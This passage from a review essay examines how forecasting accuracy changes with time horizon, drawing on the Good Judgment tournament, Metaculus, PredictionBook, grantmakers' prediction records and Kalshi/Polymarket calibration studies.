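It matters even more whether days are counted to the deadline or to the day the question resolved. Counting to the deadline, the second forecaster's expected score improves from 0.16 with 100 days left to 0.02 with ten, although she has learned nothing about the event. Counting to the day each question resolved, her score worsens from 0.04 at 100 days to 0.14 at ten, because the questions that end early are the ones where the event took her by surprise.

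Friedman and colleagues measured time horizons by counting back from each question's resolution. On questions like this one, their method is biased against finding improvement, so the gains in the table above probably reflect real information about the outcomes. Some of that information will have been about parts of the outcome that had already happened.

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, 2015) studied 743 participants over two years and found that those who updated their forecasts more often were more accurate. This could be because careful people update more often, or because updating itself improves a score averaged over days. Either way, some of the superforecasters' advantage came from following the news, which does not help someone who has to commit to a plan on the day of the first forecast.

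The same problem affects anyone who pools forecasts made on different dates. Himmelstein, Budescu and Han (2023), in *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds*, examine the trade-off between using only recent forecasts and using more of them. Their data are volunteers' forecasts of events weeks or months ahead and professional economists' forecasts for the European Central Bank, some of them several years ahead.

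If each person's forecast of inflation has a random error with a variance of 1, averaging five fresh forecasts reduces the variance to 0.2. Averaging 50 older ones reduces it to 0.02, but those forecasts also share an error from missing the latest news. The older crowd is still more accurate if the shared error has a variance of 0.1, but not if the variance is 0.3. Himmelstein and colleagues also suggest judging individuals with statistical models instead of raw scores, since people who forecast the same event at different times did not face the same task.

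### How fine an answer is worth giving

Participants could answer with any whole percentage, and Friedman and colleagues tested whether this precision made the forecasts more accurate. Intelligence analysts usually express probability in words. "We judge" implies only that something is likely to be true, which is in effect a two-step scale. Low, moderate and high confidence form a three-step scale, and official American guidelines use seven steps, from "remote" to "almost certain". Friedman and colleagues rounded each forecast to the middle of its step and scored it again. On the three-step scale, for example, everything from 67% to 100% became 83.3%.

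Across all forecasters, the Brier score got worse by an average of 31% with two equal steps, 12% with three and 2% with seven. The losses were much larger for superforecasters. The authors say their finding does not depend on short horizons, but the draft's figures show that the size of the effect depends on the horizon. The table gives the median increase in the Brier score.

| Scale | All forecasters, 29 days or fewer | All forecasters, 83 days or more | Superforecasters, 29 days or fewer | Superforecasters, 83 days or more |
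|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 42% | 12% | 757% | 63% |
| Three steps | 12% | 3% | 312% | 21% |
| Seven equal steps | 3% | 0.7% | 41% | 6% |
| Seven official steps (2015) | 1% | 0.9% | 6% | 1% |

The largest percentage losses come partly from tiny starting scores. Rounding to two steps turns every forecast into 25% or 75%, so nobody can score better than 0.0625, which is about nine times the superforecasters' median in the last month. At 83 days or more, rounding to a seven-word scale makes almost no difference to most people's accuracy. Fine detail in a forecast adds less accuracy as the horizon grows, though rounding to two or three steps still loses a good deal at the longest horizons in the data.

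Friedman and colleagues estimate that the average superforecaster could usefully distinguish about 11 levels of probability, each roughly nine percentage points wide. They looked for the coarsest scale at which the accuracy lost by rounding was too small to detect statistically, so finer distinctions may still carry a little information. Kokotajlo first wrote that superforecasters lost accuracy when their forecasts were rounded to the nearest five points, then added a note that the right figure may be ten.

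These results concern how finely forecasters state probabilities, not how specific the questions are. For example, "37%" and "unlikely" are both answers to the question of whether North Korea will launch a multi-stage missile before a certain date. Friedman and colleagues did not compare that question with a narrower one, such as whether it will launch a particular missile in a particular week, so their results give no reason to expect success on narrow questions. But narrow questions need finer answers, because their probabilities are usually low. Rounding superforecasters' forecasts to seven equal steps raised their median error by 32% on forecasts below 15%, but by only 1% on forecasts near 50%.

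### Intelligence analysts

Tetlock has said that Good Judgment beat a prediction market of intelligence professionals with access to classified information by 25–30%. But another study suggests that some analysts forecast very well. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports, and two outside experts judged the outcomes.

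The analysts' Brier score was 0.074, while the base-rate rule would have scored 0.240, which gives a skill score of 69%. They were underconfident, so they could have improved their score by moving their probabilities closer to 0% or 100%.

Mandel and Barnes split the forecasts into those that resolved within six months and those that took six months to about a year. They found no significant difference between the two groups in discrimination or underconfidence. Horizon may still matter, because the two groups contained different questions and the analysts chose what to forecast. One published example, that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months, would have been a fairly safe forecast at any horizon. Mandel and Barnes also compare a longer time frame to a larger dartboard, which is easier to hit.

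Vagueness may also have improved the measured accuracy. About a fifth of the numbered forecasts had no clear outcome, and the main analysis left them out. Giving them partial credit raised the Brier score only to 0.090, which is still very good. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) could score only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts, and again found good calibration, good discrimination and underconfidence.

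### From months to ten years

Friedman and colleagues caution that the tournament cannot show how accuracy changes over horizons of several years. A ten-year horizon is 48 times the average in their data and almost ten times the longest in the year-four chart, 375 days. If superforecasters' discrimination fell from 90% to 80% over the first year, it could then level off just below 80%, or keep falling at the same rate and reach chance after four years. The tournament's data would look the same in both cases.

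The tournament is better evidence about which forecasters to ask. Mellers and colleagues grouped questions by how long they took to resolve, and people who were accurate on one group tended to be accurate on the others. That is a reason to prefer proven short-range forecasters for longer questions. But even the tournament's longest questions were short compared with ten-year forecasts, and its participants learned from their mistakes within months, which nobody making ten-year forecasts can do.

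Much of the improvement near the close came from news that a ten-year forecaster won't have. The superforecasters' lead at 375 days is therefore more relevant to ten-year forecasts than their near-perfect scores at the close. But that lead was measured on events chosen to be uncertain over a few months, while many ten-year questions are about slow trends. The high discrimination at 25 years in Tetlock's follow-up was on slow-moving questions, many of which IARPA would probably have thought too one-sided to ask.

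A superforecaster who spoke to Kokotajlo guessed that it would be fairly easy to forecast the continued fall in the price of solar panels or computing hardware, and very difficult to forecast the appearance of new technologies. The tournament's decay curve would not show a difference between these two kinds of question.

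## Forecasting websites and a grantmaker's own records

In three data sets from public forecasting websites and a grantmaker, long-range forecasts scored about as well as short-range ones, or slightly better. IARPA chose the questions for the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, but website users pick which questions to answer and often write them too, and the grantmaker's staff write predictions about their own grants.

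### Two websites for hobbyists

PredictionBook opened in 2008. Anyone can post a question there, and anyone can declare the answer. Metaculus, which started in 2015, requires written criteria for each question, and its staff and moderators judge the outcome. The main reward for forecasters on both sites is reputation.

In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav collected about 45,000 entries from each site and compared their Brier scores with their horizons in three ways. The table gives the correlations, where a positive number means that error grew with the horizon.

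| Comparison | Metaculus | PredictionBook |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry separately | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Average score of each question | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Early and late entries on the same question | error grew | error grew |

These correlations are tiny. In the first comparison, the average error rose by 0.005 on Metaculus and fell by 0.003 on PredictionBook for each additional year of horizon. The longest horizon was just under four years on Metaculus and just over ten on PredictionBook, but the median on both was about four months.

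Within individual questions, forecasts made further ahead were less accurate, but the size of the loss was unclear. niplav fitted a straight line to the scores on each question and averaged the lines. On PredictionBook the result was sensible only after niplav dropped questions with fewer than ten forecasts. On both sites the average line was so steep that it passed 1, the worst possible Brier score, at horizons of more than a year.

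niplav also estimated how far ahead forecasts become no better than always saying 50%. One type of curve put that point at 3.6 years for Metaculus and 18 years for PredictionBook. Another put it at 75 days and less than a day. Both types must climb towards 0.25 as the horizon grows, whatever the data look like, so the estimates mostly reflect the choice of curve.

The Metaculus entries were points on the site's "community prediction", a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. At the time, Metaculus published only this median, not the individual forecasts, and released at most 101 points per question. A question about whether 2016 would be the warmest year on record had attracted 765 forecasts but supplied 101 points. Neighbouring points on the median are nearly identical, so the sample is closer to 557 questions than to 48,000 independent forecasts. niplav later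 obtained the individual forecasts from Metaculus, covering nearly twice as many questions, and most of the results held up.

An earlier version of the analysis had a worse problem, because niplav had grouped forecasts into bins by horizon and correlated the bins' scores with their horizons. This made long-range forecasts look better on Metaculus too, with a correlation as strong as −0.2. A reader, Nuño Sempere, recalculated the correlation without the bins and got 0.02. niplav agreed that binning had lost information and rewrote nearly everything. Sempere also subtracted each question's average score from the score of every forecast on it. After that adjustment, forecasts made earlier were worse on both sites, though the effect was still very small.

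### Better scores and too many expected events

In 2021 Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, did another analysis of PredictionBook, using 47,548 forecasts by 1,846 people. The fourth column below is the score forecasters would have expected if their probabilities had been perfectly calibrated. The last column is the difference between the two scores.

| Horizon | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected if calibrated | Gap |
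|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 0.024 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.023 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 0.023 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 0.022 |

Scores improved by 0.022 between the shortest and longest horizons, and a fall in the expected score accounts for 0.020 of that. The expected score falls when people state probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. In the sample behind Dillon's calibration charts, 27% of the forecasts for the next year were in the lowest tenth of the scale, compared with 44% of those for more than five years ahead. People were asking distant questions that they knew would probably be answered no.

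They still expected too much to happen. Dillon fitted a line to half the data to correct the stated probabilities at each horizon. A forecast of 50% corresponded to about 45% at under a year, 35% at one to three years, 36% at three to five and 32% beyond five. These corrections are rough, since those for horizons beyond a year worked poorly on the other half of the data, and the longest one turns a 10% forecast into a negative probability. But they consistently point to overestimation, and even the most frequent forecasters overestimated beyond a year.

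Dillon suspects that people neglect base rates. Most PredictionBook questions ask whether a particular event will happen, and it feels rash to give a plausible event less than a 10% chance when it has years to happen. People answered 50% less often on long-range questions than on short-range ones, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that they fall back on 50% when they know little.

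Dillon found that accuracy on Metaculus fell modestly with horizon. Across 798 questions, the community prediction scored 0.151 at horizons under a year, and 0.167 and 0.169 in two longer bands (lower is better). It was well calibrated in the first band but overestimated how often events would happen in the other two.

### Open Philanthropy's grant predictions

Open Philanthropy staff can attach predictions to the grants they recommend, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will have staff in two more European countries by a set date. By March 2022 they had scored 743 of these as true or false. Prieto reports a mean Brier score of 0.217. About 51% of the predictions came true, so the base-rate rule would have scored 0.25, which gives a skill score of 13%. Calibration was reasonable except at the top of the scale, where only five of the eight predictions given more than 90% came true. Discrimination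 was low, at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Prieto notes that staff make most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes.

The longer-range predictions were about as accurate as the shorter ones. About half of all the predictions looked two years ahead or less, and 13% looked four or more years ahead. If the scored predictions had the same spread, fewer than 100 of them looked that far ahead, and probably far fewer, because many long-range predictions had not come due. Chance alone would shift the average of 100 such scores by roughly 0.02, and Open Philanthropy's lead over the base-rate rule was 0.033, so skill could have fallen by half at long range without being detected.

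The sample is also incomplete. Staff had scored 55% of the 1,345 predictions that had come due. Most of the rest were waiting for a decision about renewing the grant, and some were too vague or too laborious to check. Staff usually scored their own predictions. Some predictions were about Open Philanthropy's own choices, such as whether it would want to renew a grant, and these may be easier to forecast than events outside its control.

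A second grantmaker, GiveWell, has had similar trouble with dates. According to its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), 198 of the 660 forecasts its researchers made between 2021 and 2023 had resolved. The researchers' calibration was decent, but they and their grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. In January 2022, GiveWell gave a 60% chance that its estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023. By then it had too little new data to update the estimate, so it plans to check the prediction whenever the update is finished. That would make the 15-month forecast much longer and the question less specific, because the deadline would no longer count.

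### Who chooses the questions

Prieto's explanation, that people avoid distant questions that look hopeless, would apply to all three data sets. For example, investigators may choose well-defined processes for their long-range predictions. Whether a research project will produce a certain finding depends on the steps in the research, and it gets no harder to predict if the project starts a year late.

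The explanation also fits the differences between sites. Accuracy fell with horizon in IARPA's tournament, where outsiders chose the questions. It fell less on Metaculus, where users write most questions and moderators review them, and it rose slightly on PredictionBook, where people post whatever questions they like. But Prieto proposed the explanation after seeing this pattern, and the sites differ in other ways. Prieto suggests testing it on Hypermind, a site where outside parties commission the questions. If the explanation is right, accuracy there should fall with horizon much as it did in the tournament.

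Accuracy can fall with horizon on every question and still appear to rise when the questions are pooled. Suppose a site asks only whether two countries will merge within five years and whether a challenger will win an election in six months. The answer to both turns out to be no.

| Question | Horizon | Forecast | Brier score | Score minus the question's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | 4 years | 20% | 0.04 | +0.015 |
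| Merger | 2 years | 10% | 0.01 | −0.015 |
| Election | 6 months | 50% | 0.25 | +0.08 |
| Election | 1 month | 30% | 0.09 | −0.08 |

On each question the later forecast is better. But the two forecasts made more than a year ahead have an average score of 0.025, while the two made less than a year ahead average 0.17, so the long-range forecasts look better. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, happens because the merger was always unlikely and the election was close. Sempere's adjustment, in the last column, restores the decline in accuracy with horizon, but like other difficulty adjustments it cannot show whether five-year questions are harder than six-month ones.

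Some things are easier to forecast further ahead. niplav's example is a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another. Its position a second after release is very hard to predict, but an hour later it will be hanging straight down. Question selection may reflect people's tendency to think about slow or settled processes when they consider distant dates, rather than an effort to avoid hard questions.

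### Questions that resolve early

On PredictionBook, niplav and Dillon measured the horizon from the forecast to the day someone marked the question as answered. This measure could also explain both the better scores and the greater overstatement at long range. As with the Good Judgment scores, it can mislead when only a yes can end a question early.

Suppose 100 questions each ask whether an event will happen within five years, and each event has a 40% chance. A forecaster says 40% for all of them on the first day. Eight events happen each year, so she is perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score is 0.24. If horizon is measured from the forecast to the date the question resolves, 32 of her forecasts have horizons of under four years. All of those events happened, and the forecasts score 0.36. The other 68 have horizons of four to five years. Only 12% of those events happened, and the forecasts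 score 0.18. Sorting by time to resolution therefore makes her appear more accurate at long range and far too likely to expect distant events, although neither is true.

Late judging would also distort the horizons. If nobody marks a question about March until December, a one-month forecast counts as a ten-month one. PredictionBook also records the date each answer was due, so someone could check how much of Dillon's result holds when horizons are counted to that date.

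A related problem arises when researchers collect the data before every deadline has passed. After two years, 16 of the 100 questions above would have resolved, all of them yes, so the forecaster's 40% forecasts would look much too low. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, gives the real example of the 30-year earthquake probabilities that the US Geological Survey published for California in 2008. One area with a forecast of less than 10% for a quake above magnitude 6.7 had one of magnitude 7.1 in 2019. Researchers must wait until 2038 to score the areas that have not had such a quake.

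Lehmann measured this bias in 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 events. Only 35 of the events had deadlines after the data were collected, but including them raised the share of events that happened, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. Leaving out every question whose deadline has not passed, even if its answer is known, avoids the bias. Lehmann says Metaculus adjusts for it in its public track record. The bias makes events seem to happen more often than forecast, so it cannot explain why Dillon found that they happened less often than forecast.

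Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, applied that fix and compared two kinds of Metaculus question. Some resolve on a fixed date, such as who will control the Senate after an election. Others can resolve yes at any time before a deadline, such as whether Joe Biden would withdraw from the presidential race before a certain day. Among 202 regular forecasters, events given a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions, but only 17.1% of the time on questions that could resolve early.

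Their explanation is impatience. Metaculus awards points as soon as the outcome is known, so a forecaster who said yes to an event that happens early gets her reward early, while a forecaster who said no has to wait for the deadline. If she values early points more by a proportion *r*, and the event has probability *p* of happening at all and *e* of happening early, her best answer is

(*p* + *er*) / (1 + *er*)

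which is higher than *p*. The gap between the two kinds of question remained when Hoga and Lehmann balanced the topics and compared each forecaster with herself.

Impatience alone would have to be very strong to produce the gap. To turn an honest forecast of 17.1% into 25%, *er* must be about 0.105. Since *e* cannot exceed 17.1%, the forecaster must value early points at least 60% more than the same points at the deadline. That seems a lot for points with no cash value. Dillon's explanation is that people overrate the chance of something new happening by a given date. This would produce the same gap, and neither check rules it out. It also helps explain why forecasts were too high on average for both kinds of question, by 7 percentage points for fixed-date events and 11 for the others.

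Metaculus forecasters overestimate the chance that something will happen by a certain year. Many of the distant questions that people care about take this form, so for long-range forecasting the pattern may matter more than its cause.

### Metaculus's track record by horizon

Metaculus publishes its scores and lets visitors choose how long before resolution to measure them. Grilo (2023), in *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions*, collected the figures below in March 2023. The "Metaculus prediction" combines the same forecasts as the community prediction but gives more weight to forecasters with good records and pushes the result away from 50%.

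| Time before resolution | Questions | Community prediction | Metaculus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 1,710 | 0.092 | 0.087 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 0.106 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 0.109 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 0.111 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 0.104 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | 0.182 |

The community's error was more than 50% higher one year before resolution than at resolution. The Metaculus prediction hardly worsened between one month and three years before resolution. This may mean that giving good forecasters more weight preserves accuracy at long range, but each row covers a different set of questions, and the sets get smaller at longer horizons. Grilo found that questions that stay open longer are less likely to resolve yes, and we can't adjust for this because the rows have no base-rate rule to compare against. The eight questions at five years are too few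 to show anything.

More recent evidence is mostly about calibration. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) reports that over the previous five years the community's probabilities closely matched outcomes, with about half of the observed frequencies inside a 90% interval around perfect calibration. A well-calibrated forecaster should be inside a 90% interval about nine times in ten, so half would be a poor result. The 90% may be a mistake, because Metaculus used 50% intervals in its own 2023 analysis, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be inside those about half the time.

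*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's summary of its own recent work, reports that a team of its best human forecasters beat a team of the best AI programs in each of four quarterly tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though the margin in one could have been due to luck. By May 2026 individual AI programs were close to the community prediction in accuracy but still behind the best human forecasters. The team comparisons are fairer than most because both teams answered the same questions, but quarterly tournaments are weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts several years ahead.

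### Metaculus's questions about AI

Metaculus's record on AI is weaker than its overall record. Grilo found that the community prediction scored 0.237 on the site's "artificial intelligence" category, against 0.126 on all questions. Always predicting the category's base rate would have scored 0.232. The Metaculus prediction did much better, at 0.168.

Metaculus replied in 2023 with an analysis of all questions in its four AI categories. The community's score improved to 0.207 on this larger set.

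| Type of question | Questions | Community prediction | Metaculus prediction | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 64 | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.250 |
| A number or date | 88 | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

The scores for numbers and dates are continuous ranked probability scores. For a question about next year's spending on AI, this measure treats "will spending be below this?" as a yes-or-no question at every threshold in the allowed range and averages the Brier scores. Many of those thresholds are far from any likely outcome and therefore easy, so the low scores do not show that forecasters were better at numbers. It is more useful to compare the community with a simple rule, which it improved on by 44% for numbers and dates and by 17% for yes-or-no questions. But both rules are easy to beat. The rule for yes-or-no questions always gives 50%, and the rule for numbers and dates treats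 every value in the allowed range as equally likely, including values nobody expects.

Metaculus rejected the claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance". It argued that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score worse than 0.207 on any question whose probability lay between 30% and 70%, and that AI questions are probably hard. It also simulated outcomes as if the community's average probabilities were exactly right, and the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. So 64 questions are too few to show whether the community was well or badly calibrated. The simulation assumed that the questions were independent, but Metaculus warns that a mistake about something basic, such as access to hardware, could spoil many AI forecasts at once. In that case, the 64 questions would provide even less evidence.

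The analysis doesn't break scores down by horizon, and Grilo's figures show there was little data for doing so. Only 21 questions in the narrower AI category had a forecast six months before resolution, 13 had one a year before, and one had a forecast three years before. The community scored 0.240 at six months and 0.254 at a year, about the same as always forecasting 50%, while the Metaculus prediction scored 0.119 and 0.107. With 13 questions, a single forecast of 90% for something that doesn't happen adds 0.06 to the average. The site's questions about when general AI will arrive were still open in 2023, so these scores don't include them.

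## Prediction markets: prices hours, weeks and months before the outcome

Traders on a prediction market stake money, whereas Metaculus forecasters stake only their reputation. The traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The two largest markets are Kalshi, an exchange regulated in the United States, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain and lets people trade under pseudonyms. Both publish their trades, so researchers can look up the price at almost any moment before an outcome. They therefore have far more data than Tetlock or Metaculus had, though most of it concerns events only days or weeks away.

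### From a price to a probability

People usually read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance. Traders who think the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, and those who think it is lower by selling, which amounts to buying a "no" contract for 30 cents. Their trades move the price until the two sides balance.

That price need not equal the traders' average belief. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a model by the economist Charles Manski in which traders bet their whole budgets on whichever side looks underpriced to them. At a price of 70 cents, the yes side pays 70 cents and the no side pays 30 cents for each matched pair of contracts, so if budgets are equal, 70% of the traders must be on the yes side. Those traders could put the chance of a yes anywhere from just above 70% to 100%, and the other 30% could put it anywhere from 0% to just under 70%. The average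 belief could therefore be anywhere from 49% to 91%. Under other assumptions about how much people stake, the price does equal the average belief. Because the answer depends on these assumptions, researchers check whether contracts priced at 70 cents pay out 70% of the time.

### Money locked in until the outcome

A trader who buys a contract on a distant event usually earns no interest on her stake while she waits. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out what this does to prices. Suppose a dollar paid at the outcome is worth only 1/*k* dollars to her today, where *k* is above 1 and grows with the wait. If the price is *p* and she thinks the probability is *q*, she will

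- buy "yes" only if *q* > *pk*
- buy "no" only if *q* < 1 − (1 − *p*)*k*

If a favourite is priced at 80 cents and *k* = 1.1, a trader buys only if she thinks the chance is above 88%, and sells only if she thinks it is below 78%. Traders whose estimates fall in between stay out. That range extends eight points above the price but only two below, because buyers must lock up 80 cents and sellers only 20. For most ordinary spreads of opinion, more buyers than sellers drop out, and the price falls.

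The reverse happens with a long shot at 20 cents. A trader who thinks its true chance is 13% considers it overpriced, but betting against it means locking up 80 cents to earn 20, which she would do only if she thought the chance was below 12%. Nobody corrects the price, so it stays too high. Unlikely outcomes end up too expensive and likely ones too cheap, a pattern economists first noticed at racetracks and call the favourite–longshot bias.

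Page and Clemen tested this on more than 500,000 transactions from Intrade, an earlier exchange, in 1,787 markets that lasted between 27 and 649 days. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. Prices were reasonably well calibrated close to the outcome, and the bias was strongest when more than 100 days remained. It was also much stronger in politics, where contracts at the same two prices paid out 10.9% and 92.8% of the time.

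Traders could have profited from this. Page and Clemen split the data by date and found that buying every contract priced above 50 cents and selling every contract priced below it would have returned 9.55% on average in the later half. The profit disappears for a trader who discounts future money at 25% a year. That rate is high but may be realistic for the best traders, since someone who makes 2% on each trade can earn more than 10% from five trades in a row if her money isn't tied up in a distant contract.

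Locked-up money is probably not the whole explanation. Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000, and the bias was still there. On Polymarket, traders can sometimes use the same collateral to bet against several outcomes when only one of them can happen. Selling long shots then takes less cash, which should lower their prices, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found that buyers of long shots lost no less in those markets. The bias also appears when there is hardly any wait. Bürgi and colleagues found that people who bought Kalshi contracts for under 10 cents in the last ten days before closing lost more than 60% of their money. A model with modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overstate small probabilities reproduced this pattern. Locked-up money may make an existing bias worse at long range, but it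 can't explain why politics is so different from sport.

### The calibration slope

The most detailed study of how the bias changes with horizon is by Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, who used 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le fitted a logistic regression, which relates the price *p* to the share of contracts *P* that paid out:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *s* · ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

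The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds. The intercept *a* shifts all the probabilities up or down, and *s* is the calibration slope. When *a* is 0, the true odds are the market's odds raised to the power *s*. Prices are then perfectly calibrated if *s* is 1, too close to 50% if *s* is above 1, and too extreme if *s* is below 1.

Le grouped Kalshi's trades by subject, size and time left, and averaged the groups' calibration slopes. The average was 0.99 in the last hour before closing and 1.32 more than a month before. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. With a slope of 1.32, the estimated odds are 2.33 to the power 1.32, or 3.06, which is a probability of 3.06/4.06, or 75%. In politics, the slope more than a month before closing is 1.73, so the same price corresponds to odds of 4.33 and a probability of 81%.

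The table shows Kalshi slopes at four horizons. The last column gives the probability implied by a 70-cent price more than a month before the outcome, taking *a* as 0.

| Subject | Last hour | 1–2 days | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month | 70 cents over a month out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 81% |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 81% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 76% |
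| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 76% |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 73% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 69% |

Political prices were too close to 50% at nearly every horizon. Sports prices were close to calibrated within about a week of the event, but more than a month out they were as compressed as political prices. Weather prices were too extreme in the last hour, when contracts priced at 70 cents paid out about 64% of the time, and too close to 50% at long range. Le suspects that strong opposing convictions keep political prices near 50%, that plentiful public statistics keep sports prices calibrated, and that weather traders overreact to the latest forecast. Le says these are guesses, and the data can't distinguish between them.

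The correction is proportionally larger for long shots. On Kalshi's slope, a 10-cent political contract more than a month from its outcome corresponds to a probability of about 2%. Reading that price as a 10% chance may overstate the probability fivefold.

Many contracts exist for only a day, so comparing all the trades at one horizon with all the trades at another mostly compares different questions. Le therefore repeated the analysis with four broader time bands, using only the 2,859 contracts that people traded in all four. The political slope was 1.34 in the last day, 1.24 from a day to a week, 1.34 from a week to a month and 1.63 beyond that. The sports slope rose from 0.89 to 1.37. So in those two subjects, the compression at long range isn't just due to a change in the mix of contracts. Results for crypto and weather were erratic because few of their contracts last more than a month.

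The size of the correction is less certain than its direction. On Polymarket, the political slope beyond a month was 1.08, which turns 70 cents into 71% instead of 81%. Polymarket's political markets had about nine times as many trades, which may have helped. But its slope for contracts two days to a week from closing was 2.08, worse than Kalshi's. Trades in related contracts also rise and fall together, and after allowing for this, Le estimated that about half of the variation in slopes between groups was noise. Applying one exchange's formula to another exchange's prices would be unwise.

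*The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton thesis, covers 188,509 Polymarket markets with daily prices from November 2022 to December 2025. Its overall slope is 1.112, which means a 70-cent contract has about a 72% chance of paying out. The bias appears in every subject and is larger at longer horizons. Grouping related contracts makes the bias statistically insignificant in two of the horizon bands, but the overall finding holds. Page and Clemen fitted a different curve to the older Intrade data, but it converts to an overall slope of 1.25. Data from three exchanges over two decades show a bias in the same direction.

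### What a formula can and can't fix

A correction like Le's improves calibration but can't improve discrimination. Suppose 100 contracts trade at 30 cents and another 100 at 70 cents, and 19 of the first group and 81 of the second pay out. The prices have a Brier score of 0.166, and restating them as 19% and 81% improves it to 0.154. If instead 50 in each group pay out, the best correction is to restate every price as 50%, which scores 0.25. This removes the false confidence, but the original prices held no information about which events were likelier, and recalibrating them can't add it.

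In Le's breakdown of Kalshi's Brier scores, political prices have the worst calibration but the best discrimination. Their calibration error is 0.024, while every other subject is at 0.001 or below. Their discrimination is 0.147, against 0.063 for sports, and their overall score is also the best, at 0.119 against 0.185 for sports. The thesis finds the same order on Polymarket, with skill scores of 57% in politics and 26% in sports. Recalibration can improve political prices, but it would do little for sports prices, which are already well calibrated but less informative.

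Le's breakdown pools all horizons, so it doesn't show how fast discrimination falls as the horizon lengthens, which is the more important loss for anyone looking far ahead. Bürgi and colleagues offer a little evidence on this. They followed the same Kalshi contracts day by day over their last ten days and found that the average gap between price and outcome shrank steadily, then dropped steeply on the final day.

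### Contracts on narrower outcomes

Exchanges often split one event into many contracts, such as one for each candidate or temperature range. This makes each contract more specific and seems to make long shots more overpriced. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that Polymarket contracts bought for under 10 cents lost 6.3% on average when each contract counted equally, but gained 4.1% when each event counted equally. The results differ because long shots did worse in events with many contracts.

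Page and Clemen mention research that could explain this. People seem to start by giving every listed option the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Listing more options would then put more probability on unlikely ones. Tetlock's experts made a similar mistake when he split Canada's future into detailed scenarios. But events with many contracts also differ from simple ones in other ways, including subject, so the pattern doesn't prove that splitting a question causes the bias.

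Combining outcomes also makes a bet more specific. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) found that sports parlays, which pay only if several things all happen, had biased prices even when the price of each separate outcome was well calibrated. It also found that single sports contracts were best calibrated midway through their trading period and worse in the last minutes, so calibration doesn't always improve as the outcome approaches.

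### Why operators' figures look so good

Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, has called it "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now". Several features of the data make prediction markets look more useful for planning ahead than they would be.

A market's accuracy score depends heavily on when the price is taken. Bell, a website that scores political markets, gives Polymarket and Kalshi a combined Brier score of 0.08 one day before an election. By then voters have mostly made up their minds, and the score reflects the steep improvement that Bürgi and colleagues saw.

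Many contracts are also nearly certain. About two-thirds of the prices in Bürgi and colleagues' Kalshi data were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents, and even an uninformed forecaster gets a low Brier score on lopsided questions. Bell also reports better scores for contracts that had been open for at least 60 days. Longer trading may help, but exchanges may also list easy questions, such as safe seats and hopeless candidates, earlier.

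Calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones. A forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated if one of them is elected. Operators still sometimes answer criticism by pointing to calibration. A Kalshi representative told DL News that it was "the true way to measure accuracy" and that Kalshi was "almost perfectly accurate" by that measure.

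Evidence that more trading improves accuracy is mixed. Page and Clemen found no effect of trading volume on calibration. In Asterisk (2026), the head of a company that sells AI forecasts scored Kalshi and Polymarket contracts 7, 30 and 90 days before they settled. Higher volume went with better accuracy only among contracts that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample. Thinly traded markets can be badly wrong at any time horizon. Kalshi's early contracts on COVID-19 averaged $8,000 of trading. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, one of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a threshold, which they did.

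### Independent comparisons

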